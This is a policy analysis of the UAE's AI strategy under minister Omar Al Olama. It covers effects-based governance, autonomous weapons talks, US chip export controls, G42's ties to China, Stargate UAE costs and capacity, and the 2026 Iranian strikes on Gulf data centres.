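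A country that buys technology from one power can still invite the other to a meeting. China has reasons to attend, since it too might want limits on what its rivals build. The more serious problem is that the US opposes much of what Al Olama wants the meetings to produce. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegate rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN in September 2025. The UAE depends on the US for its most advanced chips, so it is poorly placed to press the US to change its position. Al Olama made a similar point in New Delhi when he said that countries of the UAE's size "can't bully" large companies.

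Working with Switzerland may help. Its president, Guy Parmelin, wants the Geneva summit to focus on international law and has urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers do not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Small countries could at least agree, without US or Chinese consent, on common tests and conditions for the AI systems they buy.

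### The speech at the United Nations

Al Olama made his broadest proposal in July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. He called for a shift from regulation to "governance of impact and outcomes", and from individual models to whole systems that bring together governments, important sectors and society (Aletihad, 2026, *Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Al Bayan reported that he also said countries would succeed by earning trust in how they use AI, not only by owning the most advanced models.

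MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* reports that Al Olama warned in the speech that AI could become "tyrannical" by reinforcing existing concentrations of power. He also called for stronger international institutions and independent judicial mechanisms to oversee AI across borders. WAM, the state news agency, left out these remarks and gave more space to the UAE's own projects, including its plan to move half of government operations to AI agents.

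A country that wanted to govern AI by its effects would first have to identify them. If hospitals in 30 countries used the same program to decide which patients to see first, and it underestimated heart attacks in women, no single doctor would notice. A regulator would need records of the program's advice and of what happened to the patients, and would have to separate the program's mistakes from the staff's. The injured patients would then need a court that could make a developer in another country pay them or fix the program. No international court now has that power over AI companies, so the proposal needs the judicial mechanisms Al Olama calls for. He would also have to persuade his own government, since the UAE's data protection law exempts government bodies.

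The approach has advantages. A rule against missed heart attacks stays useful when developers switch to another kind of model, whereas a rule about a particular technique may be out of date within a year. The approach also avoids burdening harmless products.

The weakness of regulating AI by its effects is that somebody must be harmed first. A court can order compensation for a small harm, but that would come too late if a model helped someone make a dangerous virus or shut down a power grid. Governments require trials before a medicine goes on sale and then watch for side effects, and they could regulate AI the same way. Altman had raised this point in Dubai, when he asked what auditing and safety measures should be in place "before we deploy a super-intelligence".

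At the Geneva meeting, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed mandatory safety testing for AI that children use. "No child should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI," he said. The same week, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that the technology was advancing faster than researchers could fully understand it. If so, researchers will often be slow to identify its effects too.

Al Olama's own favourite warning, social media, is a reason not to wait for effects to appear before regulating. Governments let it spread, argued for years about whether it was harming people, and then found it hard to change. He told the audience in New Delhi that after 15 years "the only answer is that we restrict". By July the UAE had become the first Arab country to bar children under 15 from social media. He proposes constant assessment, with small restrictions along the way. That could have worked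 for social media if officials had agreed early on what to measure and had been willing to act on uncertain evidence.

### Access to infrastructure

The other priority in his speech was access. He said that technology must be available to "the many … not just the few", and Combs (2026) reported in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* that he wanted governments to prioritize access to technology and infrastructure. In February he had called computing capacity a strategic resource and said that both misusing AI and failing to use it were risks, according to Al Ain's *Yapay zekâ etki zirvesi*.

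Guterres shares the concern, warning in UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* that the digital divide could turn into an "AI divide" and then into gaps in development and security. He also wants AI companies to disclose how much carbon, water and land their systems use, because by 2030 data centres could consume more electricity than all but five countries. Building data centres in more parts of the world would also spread their environmental impact.

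Both the UAE and the countries it helps would gain from the policy. Al Olama said in New Delhi that the UAE was "blessed to be part of the haves" and had helped build data centres in Africa, Latin America and elsewhere. A country that rents computing from a foreign company can use AI but may have little control over it, since the owner can raise the price or end the service. The terms of access therefore matter as much as the number of data centres if the aim is to prevent tyranny.

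### Weapons and red lines

On October 14, 2026, Al Olama said that the major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes'*). In 2023, he said that AI-powered drones could work well in military operations, but that it would be "a big issue" if they went wrong. An earlier article on defence in The National reported his view that the main challenge was expertise, because people who did not understand a system would always face unexpected and harmful events.

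Training helps with accidents, but it doesn't stop a government from deliberately letting a machine choose whom to kill. Preventing that requires limits that the government's rivals also accept. The UAE has a stake in where those limits are set because its state-owned arms group, EDGE, makes drones and guided munitions.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, governments agree that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. They have not agreed whether to add a binding treaty.

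Al Olama spoke while countries were discussing international rules for autonomous weapons. In September, 128 countries accepted a non-binding text that could lead to such rules (The News International, 2026, *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons*). Later that month, ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin in November (Future of Life Institute, 2026, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*). At the November conference, countries committed only to developing regulations by 2028, and Russia's opposition weakened the agreement (Arab News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

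Countries decide by consensus under the convention, so a single government can block a treaty. Al Olama is right that rules the major powers don't join wouldn't cover many of the most dangerous arsenals. But if everyone waits for those powers, there will be no rules until the least willing of them agrees. Other governments faced the same problem with landmines in the 1990s and negotiated a ban outside the convention. The US, Russia and China never joined, but most countries did, and many destroyed their stocks. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to check, because a drone that picks its own targets can look the same as one that a person controls.

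A month before the weapons remarks, Al Olama set out his red lines for AI at Dreamforce, a San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce. *UAE minister* (Stan, 2026) reported this and linked to Salesforce's recording of the session. A red line is a limit that people set in advance and keep regardless of the benefits of crossing it. By setting red lines, he accepted that governing AI by its effects is not enough and that gradual restriction is the wrong response to some dangers.

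Other leaders have begun to propose such limits. On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that nations must unite behind the principle that humans always retain control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Many governments could sign that without changing anything, because "control" may mean approving each decision or only having the ability to switch a system off. The UAE could probably accept the looser meaning and keep its plan for AI agents. Under the stricter meaning, an official would have to approve every permit an agent issues, and the government would lose much of the speed it hopes to gain.

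## Chips, data centres and the Gulf's role in frontier AI

On February 12, 2024, the day before he interviewed Altman, Al Olama appeared on stage at the World Governments Summit with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for frontier AI. Huang was promoting sovereign AI, the idea that a country should own the data, models and computing behind the AI it relies on. "We completely subscribe to that vision," Al Olama replied, according to Nvidia. He said this was why the UAE was building language models and "mobilizing compute".

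### Sovereign AI and American chips

In World Governments Summit's *Omar Al Olama interviews founder of NVIDIA* (2024), Huang argued that a model trained on a country's own data "codifies your culture", including its history and common sense, and that no country should let somebody else do this for it. He compared computing to generators and farms, which a country needs before it can have energy or food. When Al Olama asked what he would do as the leader of a developing nation, Huang said he would build infrastructure first and then train a model in the national language. He said this was not expensive, and that some companies wanted to scare everyone about what were really just computers anyone could buy.

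The cultural half of the argument is reasonable, since a model trained mainly on English text may serve Arabic speakers badly. The advice to build infrastructure also suits Nvidia, which sells more chips if every country has its own data centres than if countries share a few. On the day of the talk, a subsidiary of Dubai's electricity and water authority announced that it would build a data centre with Nvidia. Huang had visited leaders in seven other countries in the previous six months. Al Olama later put the cost of one project at more than $30 billion.

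The UAE also could not buy the computers freely, because in 2023 the US extended its export controls to the country, requiring a licence for sales of advanced AI chips. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examines the effects. It quotes a UAE official who complained to CSIS researchers about being "grouped with our crazy neighbors", because the US had placed the country in the same category as Pakistan and Yemen.

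The UAE therefore has more sovereignty over some parts of its AI system than others. It owns its government data and has produced its own models, including Jais, from a G42 company, and K2 Think, from MBZUAI. If the US stopped issuing licences, the UAE could probably keep using many of its installed chips, but they would be outdated within a few years. Switching suppliers would not help much, because Cerebras and Qualcomm, which also work with G42, are American firms under the same controls, and China cannot yet match US companies' supply of advanced chips.

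In January 2026, Al Olama said the UAE wanted to offer other countries "sovereign options", meaning models they could train further and adapt. A government that downloads such a model gains some independence, because it can keep and change its copy. But if it runs the model in an Abu Dhabi data centre, it depends on the UAE for the service and on the US for the chips.

### The marriage with Microsoft

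At the Atlantic Council in April 2024, Al Olama called Microsoft's new $1.5 billion investment in G42 a "marriage". He argued that a company of Microsoft's size, with the US government's backing, would not have invested without reassurance that the two sides shared a culture and "similar moral, strategic grounds".

The investment shows that Microsoft and Washington were willing to take the risk, but the terms suggest they did not rely on shared morals. According to reporting that CSIS cited, the deal bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and requires Microsoft's permission before G42 shares the technology with other governments or militaries. Microsoft also had a commercial motive. Its officials told the researchers that, with enough chip exports, they could "lock" the UAE into American technology because switching would be so expensive. The researchers doubted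 that the expense would hold a company as rich as G42, but the lock-in strategy is close to the opposite of what Huang had recommended.

Al Olama would not call the deal a choice of the US over China, but he came closer to saying so in June 2024, when he predicted "complete alignment between the UAE and the U.S." on AI and said the country had to be selective about its partners. The two positions are consistent if the UAE wants China included when governments discuss AI but buys its own technology from the US.

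It is hard to establish whether G42 has really broken with China in AI. The company told CSIS that it had sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese firms in November 2023 and scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. One G42 representative admitted that much of the hardware had already lost a good deal of its value.

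The researchers found reasons for doubt. Bloomberg had reported that G42's Chinese investments went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser, oversees both companies. The state telecommunications company e& still worked with Huawei as well as Microsoft. One government strategist told the researchers that the UAE was putting "all our eggs in one basket" with the US, while another top-level strategist called a complete break with China "anathema". These views are compatible if officials mean to cut ties with China only in AI and keep the rest of a trading relationship worth $82 billion a year outside oil. That would require a clear line between AI and related technologies such as 5G networks, which the researchers could not find.

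The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025) reported an older and more serious allegation that G42 gave Huawei technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. US intelligence agencies reportedly learned of the alleged transfer in 2022.

The UAE's embassy in Washington supported both research trips. For the visit in late 2024, CSIS arranged some meetings through its own contacts and others with the embassy's help. The embassy also sponsored the December 2025 trip by the writer from the Foundation for American Innovation, which the Middle East Institute organised. He wrote that he was "under no illusions" about why he had been invited. Both publications contain unwelcome facts about G42, so the hosts did not control the conclusions. However, much of the evidence for the break with China comes from people who needed American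 chips.

Even an honest owner of chips might not prevent their misuse, because somebody could smuggle them to China or a customer could use them remotely from another country. G42 says it checks its customers, particularly those that train frontier models, and has adopted more than 100 American security controls. CSIS found no evidence against G42's claim that its security matched normal US commercial standards, but questioned whether those standards would be enough against a foreign intelligence service.

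### What Washington has allowed

In late 2024 the US reportedly licensed Nvidia chips for a site in the UAE that Microsoft operates. The larger change came in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus, starting with 1 gigawatt, that G42 would build with American partners. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the US in return for advanced US technology.

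The chips still needed US approval after the agreement. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. This was important because G42 itself was the buyer, but the purchase was small compared with the campus. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 35,000 of them would use 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the campus's planned capacity. The UAE will need many more approvals, perhaps from several US administrations.

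Since November 19, 2026, a newer US rule on remote use has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule would cover an Abu Dhabi data centre that rented a lot of capacity to a Chinese AI developer, but not one that served only OpenAI and UAE ministries. It probably matters less in the UAE, where buyers already needed licences, than in countries that could buy the chips freely. But it lets the US enforce the promise to keep Chinese AI companies out more directly.

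### The token factory

On December 4, 2025, Al Olama told an investment conference in Abu Dhabi that the UAE wanted to become the "world's factory of intelligence". Cabral reported in *UAE to produce 60 trillion AI tokens* that the Stargate project would produce 60 trillion tokens, about 60% of global output. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that a model reads or writes. Al Olama gave no date for reaching the target and said "so many fundamentals need to check out".

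He also did not say whether he meant 60 trillion tokens a day, a month or a year. Divided among 8 billion people, 60 trillion tokens is 7,500 each, or roughly 5,600 English words. That would be enough for everyone on Earth to use AI heavily if the figure is daily, but only one long document per person if it is yearly.

Al Olama's claim about global output suggests that he meant 60 trillion tokens a day. If 60 trillion is 60% of the world's output, the total is 100 trillion. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day, although its count includes input as well as output. At that rate, Google alone would pass 100 trillion in less than three days, so that total would be far too low for a month or a year.

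A target of 60 trillion tokens a day is ambitious but not absurd. A 1-gigawatt cluster running all day would have about 1.4 joules for each token, which may be enough for an efficient model. The 60% share is much less plausible, because other companies are growing too. Google's monthly count had been 480 trillion as recently as that spring. Tokens also differ in value, and a data centre that reached the target by running small, cheap models would not show much about the UAE's place in frontier AI.

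Al Olama said the UAE was certain of the plan "as long as our partners work with us" and it got what it needed in time. He also said the country would add capacity only as demand grew.

Asked about a possible AI bubble, Al Olama said the answer depended on the period. He said the dot-com boom was a bubble over five years, but over 20 years the internet companies became the largest in the world. That is true of the internet as a whole, but many early investors lost their money. The comparison also suits a data centre's buildings and power lines, which may still be useful in 20 years, better than today's chips, which won't be.

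Al Olama said AI had already saved about AED 500 million ($136 million) in energy production. He did not explain how officials calculated this or over what period. The sum is less than 0.5% of the cost he announced for Stargate the following month.

### What $30 billion pays for

At a conference in Abu Dhabi on January 26, 2026, Al Olama said the campus would be "larger than Monaco" and cost more than $30 billion. In *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, Cabral applied the figure to a 5-gigawatt Stargate UAE and noted that the estimate had been about $20 billion in spring 2025. A Reuters report in The Straits Times gave $30 billion as the cost of the 1-gigawatt cluster alone.

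Reuters is almost certainly right. $30 billion for 5 gigawatts is $6 billion per gigawatt, which might pay for buildings and power equipment but not for the chips. Huang told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At that rate, $30 billion is low even for the first gigawatt, and the full campus could cost $250 billion or more. Al Olama seems to have combined the size of the whole campus with the price of its first part.

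| Part of the project | Capacity | Reported cost | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | No separate figure | Due to start before the end of the year |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | $30 billion | Under construction |
| Whole UAE-US campus | 5 gigawatts | No full figure | Planned, with a new layout likely |

The first stage of the campus is behind one early estimate. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, said in December 2025 that builders would finish it in the third quarter of 2026. By June the date was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*. On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the first 200 megawatts as due in 2026. By then, no announcement had confirmed that any of the campus was running. The first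 stage will provide 4% of the planned total capacity.

Electricity is another constraint. Zanon (2026) wrote in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The four reactors at Barakah supply about that much.

### The war reaches the data centres

On September 15, 2026, Al Olama appeared at Dreamforce with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive. Benioff said Salesforce had two data centres in the UAE for backup and recovery, both through Amazon, and that "both of those data centers were destroyed" on the first day of the war. Al Olama called data centres critical infrastructure and a target. "Unfortunately they're more important than bridges," he said, because people's "whole lives" are on their devices. Stan reported that the UAE would change its requirements for data centres and stop promoting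 their locations.

The war began on February 28, 2026, when the US and Israel attacked Iran. The strikes killed Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, according to The Stack. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces, and DW described the UAE as one of its key targets.

Amazon's statements confirm most of Benioff's account. Fortune (2026) quoted Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, as saying that drones had "directly struck" two data centres in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain. According to 404 Media, the first hit in the UAE came on March 1, so Benioff's date was off by a day.

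"Destroyed" is also stronger than what Amazon has said about the second site. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that in September AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones, but was still working on the other damaged facilities. It could not restore the Bahrain service either. Salesforce opened a backup data centre outside the UAE. By the end of March it was also sending new trial accounts from the UAE and several neighbours to servers in the European Union, according to Salesforce Ben, a trade site.

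Al Olama's comparison is partly fair, because losing a data centre can stop banks, hospitals and ministries at the same time. But data are easier to protect than a bridge, because their owner can keep a copy somewhere else. AWS said most of its customers were operating again from other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Chips are more like bridges. If an attack destroyed a large AI cluster, the models would survive as files, but the owner would have to replace the hardware and might need a new US licence to buy it.

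The safest place for a backup is another country, which conflicts with the goal of sovereignty. A government that keeps all its data and computing at home may lose them in one attack. The UAE's plan to run nearly all its AI agents on government infrastructure increases this danger. One compromise is a "digital embassy", a data centre abroad where the home country's laws still protect its data. Nagraj (2026) reports in *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* that Oracle is offering this in the region.

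Keeping locations secret will help less with the largest site, Stargate UAE. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has come under attack. A campus that covers many square kilometres and uses as much electricity as a city is also hard to hide. Secrecy may work better for small data centres in ordinary buildings.

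Al Olama gave no details of the new requirements, but Reuters reported what officials were considering. The 5-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Some would be underground, and the most sensitive, such as those holding military data, might go inside mountains in the north. Officials were also planning for air defences, blast-resistant concrete and more backup power. Work on the first gigawatt would continue with some changes. Reuters could not establish what the new plan would cost or how long it would take.

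Spreading out the sites would make one attack less damaging, but it would also make frontier models harder to train there. Developers can train a model across several sites, but they prefer to use chips that are close together, because the chips constantly exchange results and distance slows them down. Running a finished model for users is much easier to divide, since each site can handle requests on its own. The new plan would therefore weaken the case for training frontier models in the Gulf more than the case for running them there.

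The region still has its other attractions, which Fortune (2026) listed as cheap energy, plentiful money and a strategic location, although the war has made the location a risk as well as an advantage. The Middle East Institute expects the Gulf states to persist with AI because it is so important to their economic plans. Daniel Benaim, a fellow there and a former US official, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for countries that had promoted themselves as safe havens. Companies will now want to know who pays for the air defences and who bears the loss if those defences fail.

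G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continually reviewed the details for security. American companies have not left. Oracle said in October that it was opening more data centres in the UAE, though it was wary of revealing where. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported in November that OpenAI had signed a series of agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment institutions and energy companies. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI thus has a reason to stay on good terms with Abu Dhabi regardless of whether its data centres are safe.
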